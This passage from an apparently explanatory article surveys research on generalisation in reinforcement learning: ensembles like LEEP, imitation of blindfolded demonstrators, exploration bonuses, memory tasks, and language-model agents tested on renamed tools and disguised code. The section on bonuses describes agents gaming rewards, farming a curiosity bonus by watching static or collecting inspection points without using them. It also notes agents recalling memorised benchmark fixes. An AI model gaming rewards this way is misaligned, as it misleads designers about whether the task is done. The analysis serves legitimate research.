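If all four policies are certain that the agent should go left, it goes left. If three are certain of left and one is certain of right, the combined policy goes each way half the time, because an action needs support from only one policy to remain possible. Its randomness therefore depends on disagreement among the four policies, unlike the randomness from an entropy bonus.

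A theorem lies behind the penalty. Ghosh and colleagues prove that policies trained jointly in this way combine into the best policy for the sampled environments, provided that the penalty is large enough:

$$\alpha \ge \frac{\sqrt{2}\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2\, n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of policies and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With four policies, a largest reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, $\alpha$ would have to be above 35,000. The experiments set $\alpha$ to 1 and used a slightly different form of penalty. In Rahme's tests on *Maze*, penalties of 1 and 10 both gave a score of about 6.5, but a penalty of 100 lowered it to 5.7. The theorem is best read as the inspiration for LEEP, because a penalty large enough to satisfy it would probably ruin training.

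### Results on four games

Ghosh and colleagues trained LEEP and PPO on 200 levels of four Procgen games known for large generalisation gaps. Both had the same total number of steps, so LEEP had to share them among its four policies. Rahme gives these scores on new levels after 25 million steps:

| Game | PPO | LEEP |
|---|---|---|
| *Maze* | 5.11 | 6.53 |
| *Heist* | 2.84 | 3.73 |
| *BigFish* | 3.89 | 4.16 |
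| *Dodgeball* | 1.68 | 1.69 |

A solved maze is worth 10 points, so LEEP solved about 65% of new mazes and PPO 51%. The gain in *Heist* is harder to interpret, because random play scored 3.2 in Keshari's measurements, between PPO's score and LEEP's. In *Dodgeball*, which Ghosh and colleagues count as a clear win for LEEP, the two methods were still level at 25 million steps, halfway through the training curves.

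They also trained both methods on only 50 mazes. PPO's score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. The same had happened to most of the agents trained on ten Rogue-Gym dungeons. LEEP's score did not decline in this way.

Performance depends on both the penalty and the number of policies. Four policies trained without the penalty beat PPO on new mazes but did not beat LEEP. Averaging the policies' probabilities worked worse than taking the maximum. With the penalty, the *Maze* score rose from 5.11 with one policy to 5.85 with two, 6.53 with four and 6.91 with eight. Each policy had the same number of updates, so the larger groups also had more training in total.

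### Results on all sixteen games

Zisselman and colleagues later ran LEEP on all 16 Procgen games. They used the original program, and where they couldn't reproduce a published score, they used the published score instead. LEEP beat PPO on new levels of *Maze*, *Heist* and *BigFish* and scored lower on the other 13 games, though several of those differences were small. The table shows eight of the games, each with 200 training levels.

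| Game | PPO, training levels | LEEP, training levels | PPO, new levels | LEEP, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Maze* | 9.1 | 9.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| *Heist* | 6.1 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| *BigFish* | 8.9 | 8.9 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| *Dodgeball* | 6.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| *CoinRun* | 9.4 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| *StarPilot* | 29.0 | 5.3 | 24.9 | 3.2 |
| *BossFight* | 8.0 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| *Miner* | 11.3 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 |

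On the last three games, LEEP barely learned to play its training levels, so its low scores on new levels are weak evidence about how well it generalises. Splitting the training steps among several policies may be part of the reason. The combined policy may also suit these games badly. A random move in a maze usually wastes a little time, but in a shooting game like *StarPilot* it can get the agent killed.

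PPO's scores on these three games also show how much the problem varies. In *BossFight* and *StarPilot* it did nearly as well on new levels as on familiar ones, so LEEP had little to improve. In *Maze* it did much worse on new levels, and even sparse attention, which helped a lot in *BigFish*, barely improved the score. Ghosh and colleagues argue that better networks can't fully solve the problem, and mazes are so far their best evidence.

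Zisselman and colleagues accept the theory but criticise how LEEP uses it. When its policies disagree, LEEP in effect acts at random, which is a slow way to explore a maze. Their own agent switches to a policy trained to explore, and scored 8.3 on new mazes. The agents in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) use uncertainty earlier, during training, when they seek out unfamiliar situations using a group of value estimates. This improved results on Procgen and on another generated game, *Crafter*.

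### What the training levels can't reveal

The theory guarantees the best average return only if the prior is right, meaning it gives the correct weight to every environment the agent might face. LEEP has no explicit prior. It approximates the range of possible environments by resampling the training levels, and resampling can't add anything those levels lack.

In CoinRun with the coin always at the far right, every resampled set has the coin there too. All four policies can learn to run right, and they will then agree completely when someone moves the coin. In the T-maze with the exit always in the west, the four sets are identical, so nothing in them would make the policies respond differently to the arrow. A designer who knew that exits can move could include this in a prior, and the best policy would then use the arrow. But that designer could just as well build the second maze. Ghosh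 and colleagues call LEEP "only a crude approximation".

Even with a good description of the possible environments, finding the best policy may be infeasible. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik and colleagues (2021) prove that efficient generalisation is impossible in the worst case, even when the environments share structure and each is easy to solve separately. They also identify a stricter kind of similarity between environments that makes efficient generalisation possible.

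Training on more layouts reduces the uncertainty that the theory is about. With unlimited training pictures, DQN would learn the right label for every picture and never need a second guess. If the number is finite, the loss depends on how often the agent's first guess is wrong and what it does next. An agent that mislabels only 1% of new pictures still loses 0.2 points per picture if it repeats each wrong guess 20 times, but at most 0.09 if it never repeats a wrong guess.

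## Agents trained so that looking first pays

The robot zookeeper does better in unfamiliar zoos if it looks through windows than if it trusts maps it often misreads. Training on reward favours relying on the map, but a robot could instead learn by copying someone who has no map. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) tried this with two Procgen games and a robot arm in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*.

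### Demonstrators who can't see the maze

Twenty volunteers each played 200 levels of *Maze* and 200 of *Heist* twice, once with the whole picture visible and once with a mask over everything except the area right around the player. In *Maze*, they took about 29 steps to reach the goal with the whole picture visible, and about 52 with the mask, when they had to search for it.

A neural network then learned to predict the player's next action from the picture, a method known as behavioural cloning. This is supervised learning without a reward, so nothing in training discourages the extra steps of a search. The mask covered only the players' screens, so the network always received the whole picture. It also had a memory of earlier steps.

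Copies of the masked players and copies of the ordinary players both came close to the maximum score on the 200 training levels. On new levels, the copies of the masked players kept improving as training went on, while the copies of the ordinary players got slightly worse. The paper plots these scores without listing them, but it gives exact figures for a smaller experiment with 100 levels of *Maze*:

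| Network copied from | Demonstrations | Total steps | Score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary players | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Ordinary players, more data | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Masked players | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

Masked players produce longer demonstrations, but the second row shows that the extra data doesn't explain the difference. Each solved maze earns 10 points, so the agent that copied masked players solved about 64% of new mazes. In their earlier work on Procgen, Zisselman and colleagues took 5 as the score for trivial play in this game. On new mazes, the agent that copied ordinary players scored below that, while the one that copied masked players scored modestly above it.

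The demonstrators were people, which probably matters. Each volunteer played each masked maze only once and had little chance to memorise it, so they had to rely on a general way of searching. But the reinforcement-learning agent with hidden walls could replay its 128 mazes until it had memorised them.

#### Pegs and holes

The second experiment used a real robot arm that had to fit a peg into a hole of the same shape. The demonstrators steered it using images from cameras on its wrist. When a mask hid the hole's shape, they had to turn the peg until it dropped in. In one test, the robot learned from demonstrations with a square and a star, and then had to insert those shapes as well as a plus and an ellipse. The table gives its success rates, including when the demonstrators saw random noise instead of a mask.

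| Demonstrator's view | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Some noise | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| More noise | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Heavy noise | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

The fairest comparison is between the network trained with a clear view and the one trained with some noise, because each learned from 400 demonstrations. The masked result may rest on twice as many, since the researchers collected 400 for every shape in the main experiment. They also gave the demonstrations themselves, knowing what they hoped to find. Still, the differences on new shapes are very large. The robot also improved on the two shapes it had trained with, so part of the benefit must come from a searching robot recovering better from small errors.

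With heavy noise, the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the robot learned little from them. Zisselman and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that each task needs its own blindfold, and a designer can hide too much or too little from the demonstrators.

#### The theoretical argument

The paper also proves an upper bound on how far the copy falls short of the best possible return, averaged over all tasks. Leaving out constants, and writing $d$ for the number of demonstrations per task, the bound is

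$$RH\left(\varepsilon_{\text{expert}} + \varepsilon_{\text{fit}} + \sqrt{\frac{I\,|A|\log(|A|/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{\log(|\Pi|\,m/\delta)}{d}\right).$$

$R$ is the largest possible return, $H$ is the length of an episode, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can choose from. The bound holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$. $\varepsilon_{\text{expert}}$ measures how often the demonstrator departs from the best action, and $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$ measures how often the copy departs from the demonstrations.

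The new idea is in the square-root term, where $I$ is the mutual information between the task and whatever the demonstrator bases its actions on, and $m$ is the number of training tasks. The term depends only on the ratio $I/m$, so halving that information helps as much as doubling the number of tasks.

Zisselman and colleagues argue that the blindfold has almost no drawback, because $\varepsilon_{\text{expert}}$ stays at zero in tasks where only eventual success counts. A detour through the maze is then as good as the shortest route. This argument would not hold in the penetration-testing simulators, where every scan lowers the return. The theorem also assumes a finite set of actions, so it doesn't cover the robot arm. Lowering the upper bound on the error also does not guarantee a smaller error.

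### Exploring without a reward for it

Rentschler and Roberts (2025) asked in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* whether an agent that only maximises reward can learn to explore. They expected it to need an environment that stays the same for a while, a memory that lasts from one episode to the next, and training that credits actions for rewards in later episodes.

They trained a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, as the agent, using DQN to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. The first task was a bandit, a set of three slot-machine "arms" with different fixed chances of paying out. The second was Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes to avoid and a goal that is worth more the sooner the agent reaches it. After each episode, they switched to a new set of arms or a new grid with probability $1/n$, so each environment lasted $n$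 episodes on average.

In the table, a score of 0 means the agent did no better than random play, and 1 means it did as well as an agent that knows the environment in advance. Thompson sampling, a standard exploration rule for bandits, draws a plausible payout for each arm from what it has seen so far and picks the arm with the highest draw.

| Average episodes per environment ($n$) | Bandit, Thompson sampling | Bandit, trained agent | Frozen Lake, trained agent |
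|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.07 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Part of this rise occurs because the agent has longer to use what it finds. Thompson sampling follows the same rule for every $n$, and its score also rises with $n$. The scores therefore don't show how much more the trained agent explored when environments lasted longer.

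Memory mattered as much. When Rentschler and Roberts cut the record from 1,024 tokens (the units of text a language model reads) to 32, the bandit score fell from 0.70 to −0.05. In Frozen Lake, which has longer episodes, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.12 with 256 tokens and to zero with 64.

Surprisingly, the bandit agent did about as well as before in the third condition, when training ignored all rewards after the current episode. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that its value estimates vary almost randomly with the contents of its record, most strongly when it has seen little, so that it behaves as if using Thompson sampling. They say this explanation has no theoretical proof. If it is right, the bandit agent tries different arms without having learned that information is useful.

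Frozen Lake gives better evidence of deliberate exploration. Giving credit for later episodes raised the agent's score there from 0.41 to 0.67. In ten trials on one grid, the agent's share of time in holes fell from about 9% in the first three episodes to 0.2% from the eighth onwards. But in some trials it never found the goal and kept walking into walls.

### How often to change the layout

These results suggest a way to work out a rotation schedule. Suppose a look lowers the return by $c$ now and raises it by $g$ in every later episode with the same layout. If the layout changes after each episode with probability $1/n$, and later episodes count for less by a factor $\gamma_e$ each, looking pays when

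$$c < g\,\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad q = \gamma_e\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

The fraction is the discounted number of later episodes in which the agent can use what it saw. With $\gamma_e = 0.9$, the value used in Rentschler and Roberts's main experiments, the fraction is 0 for $n = 1$, 1.5 for $n = 3$, 4.3 for $n = 10$ and 6.7 for $n = 30$.

If the layout never changes, the fraction reaches its maximum of 9, but $g$ drops to zero because the agent has already learned the layout in training. Looking early helps when each layout is new to the agent and lasts long enough for the information to be useful. The agent must also keep its memory from one episode to the next. Otherwise, a longer stay in one layout only gives the agent more training time to memorise that layout in the network's parameters.

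This calculation applies when the benefit comes in later episodes. In the four-box example, the agent inspects a box and wins the prize in the same episode, so the prize can move between episodes. Leaving it in place would weaken the incentive to inspect. If the prize stayed put for ten episodes and the agent remembered where it was, inspecting would save 2.25 points in the first episode and nothing in the other nine. But if the prize moved after every action, the result of an inspection would be out of date before the agent could open the box.

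Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out the best strategy for a two-armed bandit. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other has an average reward that changes from episode to episode and is usually negative. Trying the uncertain arm is worthwhile if its average varies enough between episodes, if a few pulls are enough to judge it, and if enough pulls remain afterwards. They found a sharp boundary between conditions where the best agent explores and conditions where it never tries the uncertain arm.

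Agents with recurrent networks learned roughly the behaviour that the calculation predicted. Near the boundary, however, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different starting parameters under conditions where exploring was slightly better. Some learned to explore, and others never tried the uncertain arm. If a schedule only just rewards looking, some training runs may therefore produce agents that look first, while others may not.

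### When early looking loses reward

Even a good schedule can fail if the agent has to give up reward before it has learned to use information, as with the agent that inspects a box and ignores the result. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found this failure in a bandit task where one arm always gave an above-average reward but was not the best. RL², a standard method that trains one agent with memory on its total reward, earned 56, while Thompson sampling earned 123. In a maze task with the same problem, RL² earned nothing. When Norman and Clune changed two of their three tasks so that exploring no longer meant giving up reward, the standard methods did significantly better.

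To fix this, they train two policies. One is trained to maximise return in the current episode, using what earlier episodes revealed. The other only explores, and training reinforces an exploratory episode if the first policy then beats its previous best return. After training, they test how many episodes to spend exploring before switching to the first policy. The method earned 128 in the bandit and 0.47 in the maze.

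An agent that gathers its own data can stop exploring and so never learn what further exploration would have gained. Rentschler and Roberts may have avoided this problem by training their agent on records of random actions, so it kept seeing the results of exploration even if its own policy would not have explored.

### Remembering what the agent saw

In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can replace old information with new. They joined T-mazes end to end. At the start of each corridor, a cue showed which way to turn at the next junction, and the previous cue no longer applied. The corridors were either all the same length or of random length.

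An agent with a structured memory called FFM succeeded every time with five corridors of five squares each, but only 3% of the time when the lengths varied up to five. PPO with an LSTM, an older recurrent network that learns when to forget, succeeded every time in both cases. These agents faced the same conditions in training and testing, so FFM failed to learn the varied task during training.

LSTM agents trained on corridors of random length also coped with different numbers of corridors and, less reliably, with longer corridors. FFM agents handled new numbers of corridors only when the corridor length was fixed. Varied timing seems to require a more flexible memory than fixed timing does. In a harder task, where the agent had to keep track of several moving coloured cubes, every method scored zero.

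In these mazes, the agent sees the cues without having to look for them. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) also studied tasks where the agent has to seek information out. In one, an object near the start shows which way to turn at a distant junction, but the agent sees only a 3×3 patch, so it has to go and look. Three of the five memory networks did no better than chance. With a bonus for new observations, they chose correctly at least 91% of the time. An agent without memory stayed at 50% even with the bonus, because it could look at the object but not remember it.

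The second task shows what a small penalty can do. The agent must cross a grid along an invisible path, and a wrong step sends it back to the start. It has to find the path by trial and error and remember it. Success rates for three of the networks were:

| Memory | No penalty, no bonus | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 14% | 0% | 17% |
| RetNet | 16% | 0% | 55% |
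| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 0% | 58% |

The penalty was 1/128 for each step off the path, and the reward for reaching the goal was 1. An agent could fall off a dozen times, reach the goal and still keep most of the reward. Yet all the agents learned to stay on known safe squares until time ran out. A second kind of bonus, worth less than a third of the penalty per step, also restored performance, so a bonus can work even when it is smaller than the penalty.

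### What a bonus can't do

Becker and colleagues suggested rewarding agents for scanning so that they would do it again, and these experiments show when that might work. If information is useful but the agent never discovers this, a bonus can get it to start looking. In a third task, where the agent sees a sequence on a fixed schedule and can't seek out anything more, the bonus made almost no difference. The bonus sometimes hurt performance. When Malegaonkar and colleagues directly rewarded progress along the invisible path, adding the bonus lowered RetNet's success rate from 75% to 61%.

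A bonus for inspecting boxes doesn't make the information useful in a fixed layout. Suppose the prize is always in box 1 and the designer gives a bonus of 2 for the first inspection of each box, so that the agent can't collect it repeatedly from the same box. Each first inspection brings a net gain of 1. The best policy inspects all four boxes and then opens box 1, for a return of 101. It would do the same whatever the inspections showed. The agent would therefore still fail when the prize moved, even though a designer who counted inspections would think the problem was solved.

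A well-known version of this problem is the "noisy TV". If an agent earns a bonus for observations it fails to predict, it can collect the bonus indefinitely by watching random static. In *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), Lidayan, Dennis and Russell explain such failures by splitting a situation's value into the value of the agent's information and the value of the opportunities open to it. A bonus causes trouble when it doesn't match these values, as when it rewards the agent for watching static that is always surprising but contains no information the agent can use.

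They avoid the problem with a bonus of the form

$$\gamma\,\Phi(h') - \Phi(h),$$

where $\Phi$ scores what the agent has experienced so far, $h$ is its history before an action and $h'$ its history afterwards. The agent gains when its score rises and pays when it falls. In the boxes, $\Phi$ could be 2 for each box inspected and return to 0 at the end of the episode. Inspecting box 1 then brings 2 points at once, but the agent loses them again when it wins the prize. Its total is still 96, compared with 97 for opening the box straight away.

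This bonus can't change which policy is best, so the agent can't exploit it. For the same reason, it can't make inspection worthwhile when the prize never moves. It can only help an agent discover that inspection is worthwhile in a training set where it already is.

### Exploration and unseen levels

Some exploration bonuses improve scores on new layouts. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple example with a 5×5 grid. The agent always started in one corner during training and in another during the test, with the goal in the same place. Q-learning with occasional random moves learned the route from the training corner but often did poorly from the new one. With a bonus for actions it had rarely tried, it reliably found the best route from both corners.

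On new Procgen levels, the same paper's method had a median score almost three times that of QR-DQN, the method it builds on. But the agent explores only during training. It does better because it has already visited more kinds of situation, and it doesn't learn to look around in a new level.

ExpGen, which Zisselman and colleagues introduced in 2023, explores during the test as well. They first train a policy with memory only to explore, giving it a larger bonus the more the current picture differs from earlier ones in the episode. After training on 200 levels of *Maze*, this policy collected only 1.7% less bonus on new levels than on familiar ones, although another table in the paper lists the gap as 7.7%. For a policy trained on the game's own reward, the gap was 38.8%. One possible reason is that a good way to explore a maze doesn't depend on where the goal is.

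The exploring policy can't solve the maze by itself. Reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the bonus, so the policy visits every other square and avoids the goal. Zisselman and colleagues therefore train ten more policies on the game's reward. If enough of these agree on an action (six in *Maze*), the agent takes it. Otherwise it follows the exploring policy for a few steps.

In *Heist*, ExpGen scored 7.4 on new levels, about three times PPO's score. When the researchers replaced the exploring policy with random actions, the score on new mazes fell from 8.3 to 6.2, so most of the gain over PPO came from skilled exploration. A single policy trained on a mixture of the bonus and the game's reward beat PPO at the best settings but did worse than ExpGen. ExpGen scored below PPO in *Plunder* and *Leaper*. Zisselman and colleagues warn against exploring freely where one wrong action could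 be disastrous.

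## Language-model agents trained in static environments

Most of the agents described so far started with random parameters, so they had to learn everything from their training environment. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so it may know before its first episode that keys open locks and what a search box does. That knowledge might protect it from memorising a fixed environment, or it might give the model another way to act without observing its surroundings.

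In a typical set-up, the model receives a task in words, such as buying a particular shirt from a simulated shop, and a text description of its situation. It writes some reasoning and an action, a program carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model as more text. At the end, a checker gives a reward. Many researchers train these agents with GRPO, a policy-gradient method in which the model attempts the same task several times. In its simplest form, GRPO compares each attempt's return $R_g$ with the group's average $\bar R$:

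$$A_g = R_g - \bar R.$$

Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

For a language-model agent, a layout may be the structure of a web page, the names and order of the available tools, the locations of files or the wording of a task. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, point out that if a tool keeps its name throughout training, an agent that reads the tool's description and an agent that only recognises its name make the same calls. Both earn the same reward, as with the arrow in the T-maze, so training doesn't favour reading the description.

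### New tasks and new environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one of five text environments and then tested them in all five. In WebShop the agent uses a simulated online shop, and in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine. In TextCraft it crafts items as in the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid.

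Training carried over well to new tasks in the same environment. The 7B model solved few of WebShop's harder tasks at first, scoring 17.4, but it scored 77.5 on them after training only on the easier tasks. The shop's pages and commands stayed the same, so this result doesn't show how well the agent would perform in a rearranged shop.

Changing the environment is a harder test because the agent faces different commands and observations as well as different tasks. The table gives the 7B model's scores.

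| Training environment | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |

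On average, the 7B model gained 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3.44 points in the others. The 3B model gained 51 and 3.32.

Some skills clearly transferred. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into WebShop's search box. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details instead, and its WebShop score rose by 18 points.

Training on BabyAI had the opposite effect, lowering the 7B model's scores elsewhere by 3.23 points on average. The loss came from WebShop, since the changes in the other three environments add up to a small gain. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list. That can't be the whole explanation, because TextCraft and ALFWorld don't provide a list either, yet the agent's scores there rose slightly. The 3B model's WebShop score nearly doubled after training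 on BabyAI, from 15.30 to 28.36.

Training also reduced the number of turns the agents took. In BabyAI, the 3B model went from 10.8 turns per episode to 4.2 after training on the easier tasks. Xi and colleagues interpret this as more efficient exploration, but an agent that had stopped checking things would also take fewer turns. They used another language model to classify the trained agents' failures. In every environment, more than 10% of failures involved sticking to a belief without verifying it, and in SearchQA, over a fifth involved guessing or making something up. These percentages cover only agents after training, so they don't show whether training made the agents check less.

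The language-model agents forgot much less than the DQN agents may have on the reordered networks. A model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 86.32 on WebShop, almost the same as before the TextCraft training. Training on all five environments, together or one after another, gave good scores in all of them but left none for a held-out test.

### Tools with new names

Testing an agent in a whole new environment changes too many things at once to isolate memorisation. Tajdini and colleagues instead kept the tasks and changed how the tools appeared. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-3B and the newer Qwen3.5-4B, on 3,920 examples in which the reward depended on calling the right tool correctly. They then tested the models on 2,501 requests covering 13 kinds of change that were absent from training. Some changes added typos or misleading copies of tools. Others added a cheaper or faster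 tool under a new name, so the tool with the familiar name became the worse choice.

The figures in the table are percentages of correct calls. "Neutral" means that a program replaced every tool's name with a label such as "function_01" before the model saw it, much as the role-based agent received roles in place of addresses.

| Model | Reinforcement learning | Names in the test | Original tools | Changed tools | Gap |
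|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | none | original | 63.7 | 33.9 | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | original tools | original | 73.3 | 40.6 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | original tools | neutral | 70.7 | 49.5 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | varied tools | neutral | 74.0 | 54.2 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | none | original | 84.2 | 73.9 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | original tools | original | 84.8 | 76.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | original tools | neutral | 84.6 | 73.4 | 11.1 |
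| Qwen3.5-4B | varied tools | neutral | 84.8 | 79.7 | 5.1 |

For the older model, reinforcement learning widened the gap between accuracy with the original tools and accuracy with changed tools, but most of that gap existed beforehand. The older model's accuracy with changed tools rose from 53% to 55% of its accuracy with the original tools. For the newer model, the gap narrowed. The dependence on familiar tools therefore came mainly from the models' earlier training, and reinforcement learning on fixed tools did little to remove it.

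Memorised names don't explain the whole gap either. Typos and misleading copies lowered the trained models' scores by at most 2.5 points. Nearly all the loss came from the cheaper and faster tools, which training had never rewarded the agent for preferring. Still, hiding the names raised the older model's accuracy from 29.3% to 46.0% on requests that explicitly asked for the better tool, so the familiar names must have been misleading it.

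Varied training renamed and reordered the tools and added a worse copy of each one. When the test used neutral names, this raised accuracy on the changed tools by about five points for the older model and six for the newer one. Weaker variation, which added only one similar tool and didn't shuffle the order, left tool order as an obvious shortcut. The agent then chose correctly 70.8% of the time when the right tool came first and 16.5% when the more expensive one did.

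Tajdini and colleagues argue that rotation has a further weakness, because it scores each version separately and never checks whether the agent makes the same choice in equivalent versions. They therefore add a penalty for inconsistency:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde x, \tilde y)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is what the agent has written so far, and $\tilde x$ and $\tilde y$ are the same texts with the tools renamed. $\pi$ gives the probability of choosing each tool. The method matches tools across the two versions by what they do. A second penalty compares the agent's average choices when it reasons separately about each version. Together the two penalties added 1.9 points for the older model and 1.0 for the newer one. These gains are small, and each comes from a single training run. In longer customer-service tasks, the newer model did better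 after ordinary training with the original names than after training with the penalties, even when the tools changed.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether varied training helps with a kind of problem absent from that training. A 3B model was trained on 16 kinds of change to requests and tool descriptions. In the test, the first tool call returned an error, such as a timeout, and the agent could try again. The training closed about 27% of the performance gap caused by these errors. But an agent whose first call was right could pass by repeating it without reading the error message, so the improvement may come more from retrying than from reading the errors.

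#### Learning from recorded examples

Supervised fine-tuning on recorded episodes can make agents depend much more strongly on action names. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, renamed the actions in 16 environments, first with synonyms and then with meaningless symbols, while keeping full descriptions of what each action did. AgentLM-14B's training recordings included WebShop, and its score there fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and to 3.1 with symbols.

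They also trained some models themselves. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's ALFWorld score from 46 to 51 with the original names, but lowered it from 47 to 36.5 with synonyms and from 52 to 37.5 with symbols, so the model's dependence on the original names can't have come from pretraining.

Models without this fine-tuning mostly handled the new names, although GPT-5-mini's WebShop score fell from 36.2 to 1.3 when the names were symbols. Gu and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning. Tajdini and colleagues measured much smaller changes, which suggests that reinforcement learning creates less dependence on names than imitation does, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

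### Remembered code

A coding agent might also go straight to a file because it remembers where the file is. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, looked for this in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from popular public projects. They first gave four models small parts of each problem description and none of the code. Each model gave details that weren't in the prompt, such as the name of the file to change, for more than 65% of the problems. For more than 18%, it recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests.

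Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects. They reworded the problem, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code within files and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. Renaming could turn "QuerySet" into "LedgerSuite", for example. The agents' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered them more than any other single change.

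The agents also took more actions, and about 82–84% of the extra actions were used to explore the code. They still knew how to search and did more of it when the code looked unfamiliar, unlike the memorising agent in the box example, which had never learned what to do when box 1 was empty.

To check whether the disguise simply made the problems harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to problems that people had reported after the models' release. Success rates stayed about as high, which supports the explanation that the agents had been using remembered details. But the agents still had to do more work to solve the disguised problems, so some of the extra exploration must come from the strange names.

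The memory probably came from pretraining, because these projects are public and widely copied. The experiment can't rule out later training on the same code.

### Reasoning that ignores the situation

A language model can also write reasoning that hardly depends on what it observes. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. The usual warning sign, a loss of variety in the model's output, can miss it. If $X$ is the input and $Z$ is the reasoning, the total variety splits into two parts:

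$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

The first part is the mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. The second is the variety among answers to the same input. A model can phrase its reasoning in many ways while writing much the same thing in every situation, in which case the variety is high and the mutual information is near zero.

To detect this, the researchers take reasoning written for a batch of 64 inputs and check which input makes each piece most probable. If the reasoning ignores the input, this check identifies the right input only one time in 64. Their measures of dependence on the input correlated positively with final performance, at up to 0.39, while measures of variety correlated weakly and negatively with it.

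They trace the problem to tasks where all attempts earn similar rewards. $A_g$ is then close to zero, so the reward gives little guidance. The remaining parts of the training objective, which keep the output varied and close to the original model's, act the same way whatever the input. Training only on tasks with widely varying rewards made the reasoning depend more on the input and improved performance. An agent that has mastered a fixed environment would also earn nearly equal rewards, so the same effect could add to memorisation, though the experiments didn't test that link.

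### Changing an environment from the outside

Renaming tools makes a memorised name useless but leaves the task as hard as before. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, go further by placing a layer of software between the agent and an existing environment. In ALFWorld, for example, the task might be to put a clean mug on a desk. The layer can change this task in three ways:

- A "stage" changes the starting point, for instance by hiding the mug in a closed drawer so that the agent has to search for it.
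- A "contract" changes what the agent can do or see, for instance by showing only the first two sentences of a room's description.
- A "chain" adds another task, such as heating a potato afterwards.

The environment's own checker still decides whether the agent has succeeded, so nobody has to write a new one.

A language model chooses the stages and contracts. It studies the agent's successes and failures, describes a weakness, and writes a change to the environment that targets it. It then runs the agent in the changed environment and keeps the change if the task is still solvable and gives useful practice. This method resembles those that choose game levels by regret, but it starts from a written diagnosis of the agent's weakness.

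Hiding the mug, like moving the prize in the box example, gives the agent something to find out. But if the mug is always in the same drawer, the layout is still fixed. If an agent already succeeds every time in the original environment, its score doesn't show what it has memorised. The language model then makes the task harder, but without evidence of which change would expose a shortcut.

The best-known results for EnvHarness come from a model with fixed weights, not from reinforcement learning. The model practised in the changed environments, and the researchers turned its experience into written advice for it to use in the test. On the held-out part of ALFWorld, it succeeded 70.4% of the time, compared with 61.4% when the advice came from the original environments. On SWE-bench Verified, it took an average of 49.6 steps instead of 55.0.

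With reinforcement learning, the gains were smaller and appeared mainly on familiar tasks. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training environments | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, held-out | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4 | 89.6 | 75.6 |
| Changed by EnvHarness | 87.9 | 88.8 | 79.2 |

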